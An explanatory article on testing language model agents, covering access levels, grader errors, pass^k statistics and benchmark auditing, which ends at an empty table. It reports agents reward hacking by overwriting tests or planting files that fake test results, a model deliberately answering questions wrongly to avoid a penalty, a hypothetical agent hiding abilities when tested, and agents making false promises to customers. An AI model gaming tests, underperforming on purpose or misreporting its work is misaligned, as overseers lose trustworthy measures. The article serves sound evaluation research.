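# White-box and black-box evaluation of language model agents

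## What do "white-box" and "black-box" mean when an agent is tested?

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. Companies now sell agents that write software, browse the web and deal with customers. Before relying on such an agent, people need to find out what it can do and how it fails, usually by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark.

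A black-box test uses only the inputs the agent receives and the outcome it produces. A white-box test also uses information about how the agent or the test works, such as the record of the agent's steps, the program that scores it, or the numbers the model computes while it runs. Most agent benchmarks report only outcomes, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

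### The parts of an agent test

Testing a plain language model requires a prompt, a response and a rule for marking the response. Testing an agent requires a more complex setup. For example, a customer might ask an airline's service agent to refund a ticket that is non-refundable under the airline's policy. A good agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and declines. Test designers include requests like this on purpose. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of simulated customer service, were impossible by design.

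An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that make the model an agent. In the refund test, the scaffold puts the airline's policy into the model's prompt, offers tools for looking up bookings, cancelling them and paying refunds, and feeds each tool's result back to the model until the conversation ends. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. The scaffold can have a large effect on the score. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which supplying a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%.

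The environment is whatever the agent acts on. Here it is a database of bookings and a simulated customer, usually a second language model with instructions about what to ask for. The harness is the software that starts the environment, runs the agent, records what happens and calls the grader. The grader scores the result and can be a program, another language model or a person. For the refund test, it can be a short program that compares the database after the run with the one a correct run would leave. Since a correct run pays nothing out, that is the starting database.

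The transcript records the prompts, written reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer from one run. Kirgis and colleagues would add the grader's input, marking rules and decision, because graders make mistakes too. They also warn that it can be hard to tell exactly what text the model received, since the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that serves the model may each have added some.

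The outcome of a run is the state in which it leaves the environment, which may differ from what the agent reports in the transcript. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

(The word "harness" causes trouble in this literature. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which runs the test, from an "agent harness", which is the scaffold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats harness and scaffold as one thing and warns that a restrictive one can hold the model back. It helps to keep them apart, because a fault in the scaffold belongs to the agent under test, while a fault in the software that runs the test belongs to the test.)

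Suppose four agents take the refund test. One looks up the booking, finds the fare rule and declines the refund. One returns an empty message. One tries to pay the refund, but garbles the tool call, gets an error and gives up. One tells the customer that the money is on its way but never calls a tool. The database is the same after all four runs, so the grader passes all four.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned nothing on the airline tasks of τ-bench. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

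### Where the two words come from

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms from the literature on security and software testing. A program is a black box if the tester can only run it and look at its output, and a white box if the tester can also read the source code. They argue that auditors of AI models, who run structured evaluations to look for risks, need more than black-box access. They distinguish four levels of access.

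With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions, attack the system by hand with prompts meant to provoke a failure, automate the search for such prompts by trial and error, or try attacks that worked on another model.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and how much the auditor sees depends on what the developer shares. For example, an auditor who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can search for an attack by checking whether a forbidden answer becomes more likely.

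White-box access is access to the whole model: its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input), its gradients (how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly), and permission to fine-tune it (train it further). An auditor can then use gradients to compute attacks, change activations directly, trace which internal mechanism produces a behaviour, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy its weights.

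Outside-the-box access is information about how developers built the system and how they use it: methods, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, and results of internal tests. It is a separate kind of access, not a level above white-box access. By Casper and colleagues' account of the access each technique needs, an auditor with only outside-the-box information cannot run any test questions, and an auditor with all of the model's weights still cannot inspect its training data.

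### Why an agent needs a finer division

These levels suit a model, which is a single object with inputs and outputs. The refund test involves several objects, and it is not obvious which one is the box.

The same tool call in an agent's transcript can be black-box information for one evaluator and white-box information for another. The model outputs every step that the agent writes, so an auditor who queries the model directly can see those steps with black-box access. But an airline that buys a finished service agent may see only the chat with the customer and the state of its own database, so for the airline, the intermediate steps are internal to the system.

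The grader is hard to classify for a different reason. Casper and colleagues define outside-the-box access as information about the system under audit, including its source code. The grader is part of the test, and a different group of people often wrote it. An evaluator could have complete documentation of the agent without knowing how the refund test decides which agents pass.

For agents, the term "white-box" alone doesn't specify whether the evaluator can see the transcript, the test code (the source code of the environment, harness and grader), or the model's internals (its weights and activations). It is therefore more useful to ask about each kind of access separately.

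In practice, a person can have some of these kinds of access without the others. A researcher who runs a commercial model through its paid interface on an open-source benchmark can read all the test code and most of the transcript, but can't see the model's internals. Someone who downloads a model with public weights and submits it to a benchmark with a secret grader can inspect the model but not the grading code. A person who has run no tests may still have transcripts to read. Kirgis and colleagues note that SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, three leaderboards for agents that do programming and command-line work, have begun releasing logs alongside scores.

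In the refund test, with the four agents from before, each kind of access turns up something different.

| What the evaluator can see | What it reveals in the refund test |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outcome only | The database holds no refund; all four agents pass |
| Transcript | One agent checked the fare rule, one stayed silent, one tried to pay and failed, one made a false promise |
| Test code | The grader compares databases and nothing else, so an agent that does nothing will pass; the evaluator can know this before any run |
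| Model internals | Possible evidence of whether the model had registered the fare rule, or had recognised the request as a test, when it declined |

None of the rows makes the others unnecessary. The grader's code shows that an agent that stays silent will pass, but not whether any agent actually stays silent. The transcript shows that one agent tried to pay, but its only evidence of why the polite agent declined is the model's written reasoning. Activations may help explain why. Researchers usually study them with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations, whose output is a statistical estimate about the model. The evaluator still has to look in the database to find out whether the customer got any money.

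A test can also be white-box when only the grader, and no person, reads the transcript. Anthropic sketches a test in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. One check looks in the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Others check that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the conversation took no more than ten turns, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy. The database check needs only the outcome, but the rest use the transcript, so the combined score is a white-box result of the transcript kind.

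MiniMax (2026), a Chinese AI company, uses the terms in another way that can mislead. It calls an agent used in training white-box if the training system can see how the agent's scaffold handles context, meaning how it trims or summarises a long conversation to fit the model's input. With a black-box agent, the training system records only the context that reaches the model at each request, the model's output and the observation that comes back. These records already make up most of a transcript, so a black-box agent in MiniMax's sense can be quite open to an evaluator who wants to follow its steps.

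### What the evaluator sees and what the agent sees

The agent and the evaluator may have access to different information. In the refund test, the agent has the airline's policy, the customer's messages and the results of its tool calls. It does not have the simulated customer's instructions, the answer key or the grader, but the evaluator may have all three.

Some papers call an environment "black-box" because its workings are hidden from the agent being tested. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 96 "black-box environments", each with a hidden rule that turns inputs into outputs. In one type of task, the rule is a cipher. The model chooses plain text to submit and gets the encrypted version back, for 10 or 20 turns, and must then encrypt text it has not tried. The rule is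 hidden only from the model, since the researchers have the code for every environment.

Even the model can sometimes see part of what happens inside the box. In the logic circuit tasks, it receives the output of every gate, not just the last one, and in the algorithm tasks, it can ask for the values of variables partway through the program. Yin and colleagues still use the term "black-box", which is reasonable because the model has to infer the rule. Their use of the term doesn't refer to whether an evaluator judges an agent by outcomes alone.

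The mismatch can also be reversed. An agent with access to the test's files may be able to read the grader, and it could then engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

### From a score to an ability

People who read a score usually want to know about an ability. They would like "passed the refund test" to mean "can apply the airline's rules". Zhu and colleagues split that inference into two links. Task validity holds when a task can be solved if and only if the agent has the ability that the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent in fact did the task. Write A for "the agent has the ability", S for "the agent succeeds at the task" and P for "the grader reports a pass". Then the two conditions are

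A ⇔ S (task validity) and S ⇔ P (outcome validity),

and only when both hold does A ⇔ P follow, which is what the reader of the score was assuming all along. The equivalences are an ideal, of course. Agents vary from run to run, and one that succeeds nine times in ten has the ability in some sense and will still fail now and then.

Task validity and outcome validity can each fail in two ways. Task validity fails if an agent that knows no fare rules can succeed anyway, or if a competent agent cannot succeed because the tool for looking up bookings is down. Outcome validity fails if the grader passes the agent that promised the customer money, or if it fails an agent that followed the rules because the answer key is wrong. Wrong answer keys have occurred in airline tasks much like the refund test. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, part of a public leaderboard for agents, offers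 a cleaned set of 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Some of the excluded tasks had answer keys that contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling.

Whether the silent agent exposes a failure of task validity or outcome validity depends on how the task is defined. If the task is "leave this booking alone", the agent did it without having the ability being tested, so task validity failed. If the task is "work out that the refund is not allowed and tell the customer", the agent did not do it but the grader passed it, so outcome validity failed. Zhu and colleagues introduce the case as their example of broken task validity, and later list it as a violation of an outcome validity check, which requires the correct final state to be too complex to reach by trivial changes. The choice of label probably matters little, but the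 case is ambiguous because comparing two databases does not specify what the agent was supposed to do for the customer.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and used it to get the customer a better result. The grader marked the run as a failure, but Anthropic thinks the model's solution served the user better than the expected one. If the test is meant to measure how well an agent serves customers, the grader is at fault. An airline that wanted to know whether the agent would keep to the intent of its policy might well agree with the grader.

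## What can a test of inputs and outcomes alone establish?

An outcome-only benchmark grades each run as a pass or a fail and reports the number of passes as its main result. How informative that number is depends first on how the grader decides whether a run passed.

### How the grader decides

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores its airline and retail tasks mainly by checking the final state. It multiplies two results, each worth 0 or 1. The first is whether the database after the run matches the correct end state, and the second is whether the agent's messages contain certain required strings. In one retail task, a customer wants to return one item and exchange two others, and asks how much each option would save. The agent must make the right change to the database and also mention "54.04" and "41.64".

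Comparing databases works only if there is exactly one correct end state. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote the simulated customer's instructions to settle every choice, including the payment method. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved, in case the instructions were ambiguous.

Programming benchmarks usually use unit tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves correctly. SWE-bench gives the agent a problem report from a real open-source project and a copy of the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the agent edits the code without seeing the tests and succeeds only if every test then passes. The tests come from a human programmer's original change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that such tests can be too strict, because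 their writers wanted to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

String matching takes fewer resources but is more brittle. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. A web agent asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine may correctly name Acadia National Park in a full sentence and still fail, because the grader accepts only the exact string "Acadia National Park".

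A language model can grade the answer instead, and it would probably accept the sentence about Acadia. Many model graders also read the agent's steps, and a test that uses such a grader is no longer black-box.

### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate is the share of runs that pass, averaged over tasks. Since an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, two other measures describe what happens over k independent runs of the same task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt and discard the rest. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that all k succeed, which is closer to what an airline needs from a service agent. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, then for that task

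pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

and the benchmark averages these values over its tasks.

Nobody knows p, so it has to come from the data. Suppose the harness runs a task n times, with n at least k, and x of the runs succeed. It is tempting to estimate pass^k as (x/n)^k, but on average this comes out too high. Yao and colleagues give an unbiased estimate. Write C(x, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from x. Then

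pass^k ≈ C(x, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − x, k) / C(n, k).

The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Each group has probability p^k of being all successes, so the share equals p^k on average. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 5, 6 of the 56 groups are all successes, which gives 0.11, while the simpler but biased estimate (6/8)^5 gives 0.24.

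Agents with the same success rate can differ widely on these measures. The three agents below all average 0.8. The last column gives a consistency score from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), calculated by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's probability of passing a task. A task counts 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time.

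| Agent | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at every task with probability 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Probability 1.0 on half the tasks, 0.6 on the other half | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Always passes four tasks in five, never passes the fifth | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A business could use the third agent by not assigning it the tasks it consistently fails, but this wouldn't work for the first agent, which may fail at any task. An evaluator can find these differences from outcomes alone, provided they run each task several times.

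In 2024 Yao and colleagues measured a success rate of about 61% for GPT-4o on the retail tasks and a pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, of about 25%. They correctly concluded that the agent was inconsistent, but its inconsistency varied between tasks. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%, so much of its success must have come from tasks that it solved nearly every time.

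A scaffold can also make several attempts within what the benchmark counts as one run. HumanEval, an early set of short programming problems, comes with example test cases, so an agent can keep writing programs until one passes them. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) built a simple agent that did this up to five times, with a little more randomness at each attempt. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent designs, one of which cost over 50 times as much to run. An evaluator can't detect the retries from a pass or fail result, but can get a hint of them from the cost of the run, which can be recorded without inspecting the agent's internals. This is part of why Kapoor and colleagues want benchmarks to control for cost.

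### What grader errors do to a score

So far the grader has been perfect. Suppose instead that the agent truly succeeds on a share c of its runs, and that the grader passes a share a of the failed runs (false passes) and fails a share b of the successful ones (false fails). The passes then consist of the successes that the grader recognised, c(1 − b), and the failures that it let through, (1 − c)a. The observed score is

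s = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a.

Collecting the terms in c gives s = a + c(1 − a − b), and therefore

c = (s − a) / (1 − a − b),

as long as a + b is less than 1, meaning that the grader does better than chance.

Suppose a benchmark reports a score of s = 0.60. If the grader passes 10% of failures (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of successes (b = 0.2), the agent's true success rate is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. If a = 0.4 and b = 0, it is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The two agents get the same score, though one succeeds more than twice as often as the other. Running more tasks doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of s more precise. An evaluator who knows nothing about the grader can't rule out any true success rate from 0 (with a = 0.6) to 1 (with b = 0.4).

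The two kinds of error cancel when c = a/(a + b). The score is too high for agents with c below that value and too low for stronger agents. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, for which the errors cancel at c = 0.75. With this grader, the gap between any two agents' scores is 0.6 of the true gap, because s changes by only 1 − a − b for each unit of c.

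Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. To use it on a benchmark, Lee and colleagues have people label a set of responses that the grader has also marked, then estimate a and b from the disagreements. The human labels add information that the pass/fail column does not contain.

Lù and colleagues measured these errors by having experts review 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks. The benchmarks' rule-based graders passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful, so b was about 0.44. Of the runs that the rules passed, 83.8% were real successes. Model graders erred in the other direction. One using GPT-4o passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but only 69.8% of the runs it passed were real successes. These graders are now old, and their error rates may not apply to current ones. The expert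 labels are also imperfect, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs that both labelled.

A grader's errors are more of a problem when they differ between agents, because they can then change the ranking. On WebArena, the experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and that of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model, at 33.3%. The rules reversed this order, with rates of 25.6% for GPT-4o and 29.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, about 17 and 4 points lower than the experts' figures. The GPT-4o grader also reversed the order, with 50.0% and 52.6%.

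A correction that assumes equal error rates can fail in the same way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on exam questions. In biology, one grader's value of 1 − a − b was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator about elevenfold. A biology comparison that used a single correction for both models ranked the worse model higher, with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's errors separately for each model before sharing a correction between them, which requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to save.

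Inspection sometimes reveals that a faulty grader has lowered a score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research results, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Some of the 53-point gain came from the scaffold change rather than from correcting grader errors.

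### The case for testing from outside

Even so, a grader with known error rates gives a usable score, and outcome tests have advantages that no other kind of test fully shares.

Black-box tests work on closed systems. An evaluator needs permission to send inputs and a way to check results, and the company that sells the agent can keep its weights, prompts and code private. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use this as part of their argument that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should have. Black-box access also lets an auditor try situations that have not yet come up, before the system goes on sale.

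Tests of inputs and outcomes can also compare agents of any design. The refund test applies unchanged to a single model with three tools, a team of models that check each other's work, or a human clerk. A test that uses activations needs rebuilding for each new model, and one that uses tool calls needs adjusting when the tools change. Cen and Alur note that a standard outside test still works when the developer changes its methods, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

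An outcome test measures behaviour, which is what the airline is paying for. Cen and Alur consider inspecting the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights. They find the same weakness in each, because many different models can come from the same ingredients, so an evaluator needs the trained model itself to see what it does. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every part.

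The last advantage of grading only the result is that the agent can reach it by any method. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid methods that the test's designers had not thought of. However, the designers still decide which results pass, and Opus 4.5's airline loophole and the sentence about Acadia both failed outcome checks.

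### Where outcomes run out

If an agent does something disastrous in one run out of a thousand, a 100-run test will miss it about 90% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues cite much stricter safety targets from other fields, an industrial standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000 and an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets the industrial standard would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. Even that assumes that the test runs resemble real use, because more runs won't reveal a failure whose trigger appears in none of the test inputs.

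Averaging also makes rare, severe failures hard to see when they occur. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look fine. Outcome testing can avoid this problem by reporting severe failures separately. A deleted database, for example, is an outcome that a grader can check for.

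It is harder to establish what process an agent followed. Yao and colleagues conceded from the start that a perfect τ-bench score may be "necessary but not sufficient", since an agent might issue a return without first getting the customer's confirmation and still leave the database in the right state. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-bench and found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of them. A common breach was to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade but which need not harm anyone. The cases in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) are more serious. A model grader flagged 32 fully successful airline runs by GPT-5, and a review confirmed 30 of the flags. In some runs the agent had offered compensation that the policy did not allow, and in others it had misstated the cancellation rules.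 The customer could see both of those errors, so a test that counted the conversation as part of the outcome would catch them, but it would not catch a skipped identity check. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent may even consider deceiving its evaluators and then decide to answer honestly, in which case its outcomes will match those of an agent that never considered it.

An agent's work may pass a test and still be unacceptable on the job. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by agents, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that humans had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled the agents' results to that baseline.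 After scaling, the agents' rate of acceptable patches was still about 24 percentage points below their rate of passing the unit tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some reviewers objected to poor style, others to patches that broke other code or did not fix the problem.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to the reviewer, as a human contributor normally would, and that better prompting might remove many of the objections. The newest model dates from late 2025. False fails were rare in a small check, where the tests had rejected a valid patch for one of 27 issues. Still, the result shows that a and b depend on what the reader means by success, because the same unit tests can measure very well whether a patch fixes the reported fault but poorly whether it is ready to merge.

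### Two imaginary agents

Some critics hold that outcome tests prove nothing beyond the inputs tested unless the evaluator adds assumptions. Two deliberately unrealistic agents illustrate the claim.

The first is a look-up table that contains a correct response for every input in the test and nothing else. It gets a perfect score despite having no ability.

This argument is logically sound, but the evaluator can guard against such a table without examining the agent's internals. Suppose the developer must finalise the agent before the evaluator draws new tasks at random from the kind of work the agent is meant to do. A table that covers 90% of that work has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of passing 100 such tasks. This calculation holds however the agent works internally. It relies on an assumption about how the tasks were chosen, which the evaluator can make true. This fits Cen and Alur's account,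 in which an audit needs a stated model of where its evidence comes from before anyone can draw a conclusion. The table remains a concern for a public benchmark with a fixed list of tasks, because a model may have memorised the answers.

The second agent can tell when it is being tested. During tests it passes each input to a component that lacks some dangerous ability, so testing does not reveal that ability. The rest of the time, the agent uses it freely.

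New tasks do not help against this agent, because it responds to whatever distinguishes a test from real use, and new tasks in the same simulated airline are still simulated. Random sampling supports a conclusion about deployment only if the test inputs are a fair sample of deployment inputs, and they are not if they contain a cue the agent can detect. The second example therefore succeeds where the first mostly fails. A run cited by Kirgis and colleagues makes it more plausible. In that run o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty and that it should therefore answer some incorrectly. Cen and Alur claim at one point that black-box results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, and elsewhere they list achieving this match among the unsolved problems.

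The trigger needs a cue, so an outside tester can try to remove differences between test and use that might provide one. Replaying recorded customer requests against a faithful copy of the booking system removes many of them. This is much harder for the most dangerous abilities, since there may be no real requests to record and nobody would want the agent to carry them out.

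## What does reading the test code reveal?

An evaluator who has the source code of the environment, harness and grader can look for false passes and false fails before any agent runs. Reading the code for the refund test takes a minute, but benchmarks with hundreds of tasks take much longer. Researchers have written checklists for this review and, more recently, programs that use language models to read the code.

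### A checklist applied to ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist from 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. Its yes-or-no checks are based on good practices from these benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported, software testing methods and lessons from the team's own work.

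The checklist has three parts. Task validity covers tools and the environment, for example whether the harness clears leftover data before each task. Outcome validity has separate checks for each type of grader. If the grader matches strings, the evaluator checks whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. If the grader compares end states, the evaluator checks whether the correct state is complex enough that a trivial change won't produce it. Reporting covers what developers tell their readers, including known flaws, confidence intervals and the scores of trivial agents.

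When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. They also used it to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites with known security holes. When reading the test code suggested a flaw, they ran an experiment to measure its effect.

| Benchmark | Fault in the test | Size | What the figure is |
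|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | On impossible tasks, an unchanged database counts as success | 38% | Score of an agent that does nothing |
| τ-bench, airline | A reply also passes if the required text appears anywhere in it | 40% | Score of an agent that outputs all the data |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% | Score open to an agent that does so |
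| WebArena | String matching ignores extra text, and a model grader accepts some wrong answers | Up to 5.2% too high | Estimated error in agents' scores |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics processors) | The test inputs vary too little | 31 points too high | Re-test of programs that a model had already written |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (desktop use) | Live websites changed after release | 28 points too low | Error in an existing agent's score |
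| CVE-Bench | The grader accepts signs of an attack that did not happen | About 33 points too high | Agents' scores before and after the repair |

The KernelBench figure is an error in results that researchers had already obtained, so it can be subtracted from them. The τ-bench figure, the silent agent's 38%, is instead a baseline that readers need in order to interpret other scores. Zhu and colleagues describe it as an overestimate, but subtracting it from the GPT-4o agent's 35% would give a negative success rate. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the impossible tasks that the silent agent passed, presumably by changing something it should have left alone.

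KernelBench's test code looks sensible but can pass incorrect programs. The agent writes a fast version of a given calculation, and the grader runs it and the original on random inputs to check that they agree. Only the values were random. The inputs always had the same shape and memory layout, so a program that broke on other shapes still passed. For some tasks, even the values made no difference. One calculation turns a list of n numbers into proportions that add up to 1, then averages them. The result is always 1/n, so a program that ignores its input and returns 1/n would pass. Zhu and colleagues had a language model propose extra test cases, checked them by hand, and ran them on programs from an earlier project to get the figure of 31 points.

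In CVE-Bench, one check counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not carried it out. This fault alone added 32.5 points to success rates. The developers found a second fault in trial runs, after agents succeeded at one type of attack suspiciously often. The agents could directly access a server that they were supposed to reach only through the website under attack. Blocking that access lowered success rates by 10 points.

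### When the instruction and the grader disagree

Some faults appear only when a task's files are compared. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe BenchGuard, which has a language model search for contradictions between a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings. They tried it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. In one task, the instruction named a data file, but the reference solution used a different one. In another, the agent had to list drugs in a standard chemical notation, but the grader searched for the drugs' ordinary names. In both tasks, an agent that followed the instruction exactly would fail.

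The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 such defects, which annotators and nine subject experts had missed over several rounds of review. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the curse of knowledge, in which people who have written a solution tend to read its hidden assumptions into the instructions. On 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, they compared BenchGuard with a separate expert review that had found 24 issues. Five models together found 20 of them, and the audit cost less than $15.

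Automated reading is practical on a large scale. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran an auditing agent on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, some for agents and some for plain models. The agent reported a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 20.6% for benchmarks of agents and tool use, 14.1% for coding and 42.2% for safety. A typical fault is an instruction to search a project's history with a tool that the environment doesn't contain.

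Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked 56 of the reports of major issues by hand and found that 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. If those rates held across all the benchmarks, the true share of tasks with major issues would be about a fifth. This estimate is rough because the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks.

Excluding the tasks with reported issues raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The rise alone is weak evidence that the tasks were faulty, because an auditor that simply flagged hard tasks would also raise the average. The hand checks are better evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor also had transcripts, 23 of 25 sampled issue reports were fully correct.

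### A grader that trusts the agent

The faults described so far affect honest or idle agents. Other faults matter only if the agent reward hacks, and SWE-bench has a well-known example.

The SWE-bench harness applies the agent's patch to a project inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, then runs the project's tests there and reads the results from their output. Before running the tests, the harness restores the test files that belong to the original fix, but it leaves other files that the agent has added. The testing software automatically loads certain kinds of file, so a patch can add one that changes how the tests report their results without fixing anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used this flaw to pass all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

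The grader accepts a report from a place that the agent controls. This is a flaw in the design, not in the unit tests, so better tests wouldn't help. The refund test would have the same flaw if its grader read a file in which the agent had written what the database contained, instead of opening the database.

Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. They also wrote a list of 30 questions that developers can use to check for these causes. The repairs below come from that list.

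| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | Agent and grader share files, programs or a running process | Run the grader outside the agent's container |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read or look up the reference answers | Keep answers off any system the agent can read |
| Agent's text run as code | The grader executes something the agent wrote | Treat the text as data and reject unexpected formats |
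| Persuadable judge | A model grader receives the agent's text mixed in with its own instructions | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check with fixed rules |
| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains many possible answers | Require close matches for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some path through the grader awards a pass without checking the work | Send every task through the full scoring |
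| Trust in untrusted output | The grader takes its result from a log or file the agent could have written | Produce the result outside the agent's reach |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights it doesn't need, such as administrator access | Grant only what each task requires |

The classes overlap, and flaws often combine. For example, internet access does no harm by itself, but it matters a great deal if the answers are online.

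### Breaking benchmarks on purpose

A suspected flaw is hard to confirm by reading the code alone. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to find flaws and then prove them by getting a high score without doing the tasks.

BenchJack works in three stages. It first maps the evaluation by finding the scoring functions, the task files and every point where the agent's output reaches the grader. It then scans the code for the eight classes of flaw, with help from ordinary code-checking tools, and records where each flaw is, how severe it is and which tasks it affects. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and improves it until the score stops rising. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point, leave the benchmark's code unchanged before the run, and use only information and actions that an agent under test would have.

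BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits passed about 90% or more of the tasks in nine of them without solving any. In the tenth, AgentBench, they passed 300 of 903. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how vulnerable a benchmark is. Isolation failures were less common than gaps in scoring logic, but one isolation failure could make every task exploitable.

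Two of the scores look too high under BenchJack's own rules. On WebArena, the program that stood in for the agent's model also answered the grader's calls to its judge model, which an agent under test could not normally do. The exploit's perfect score therefore includes some tasks that a real agent would have had to pass another way. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the exploit recovered the answers from downloaded public data, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. Neither problem affects the SWE-bench result.

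### Repairs that hold and repairs that don't

BenchJack can also help repair a benchmark. A second coding agent uses the exploit and the list of flaws to patch the benchmark's code. BenchJack then audits the patched version and tries to break it again. This repeats until BenchJack can no longer find a working exploit or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

The first round of patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits. New exploits often worked almost as well.

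| Benchmark | Tasks exploitable at first | After one round of patches | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
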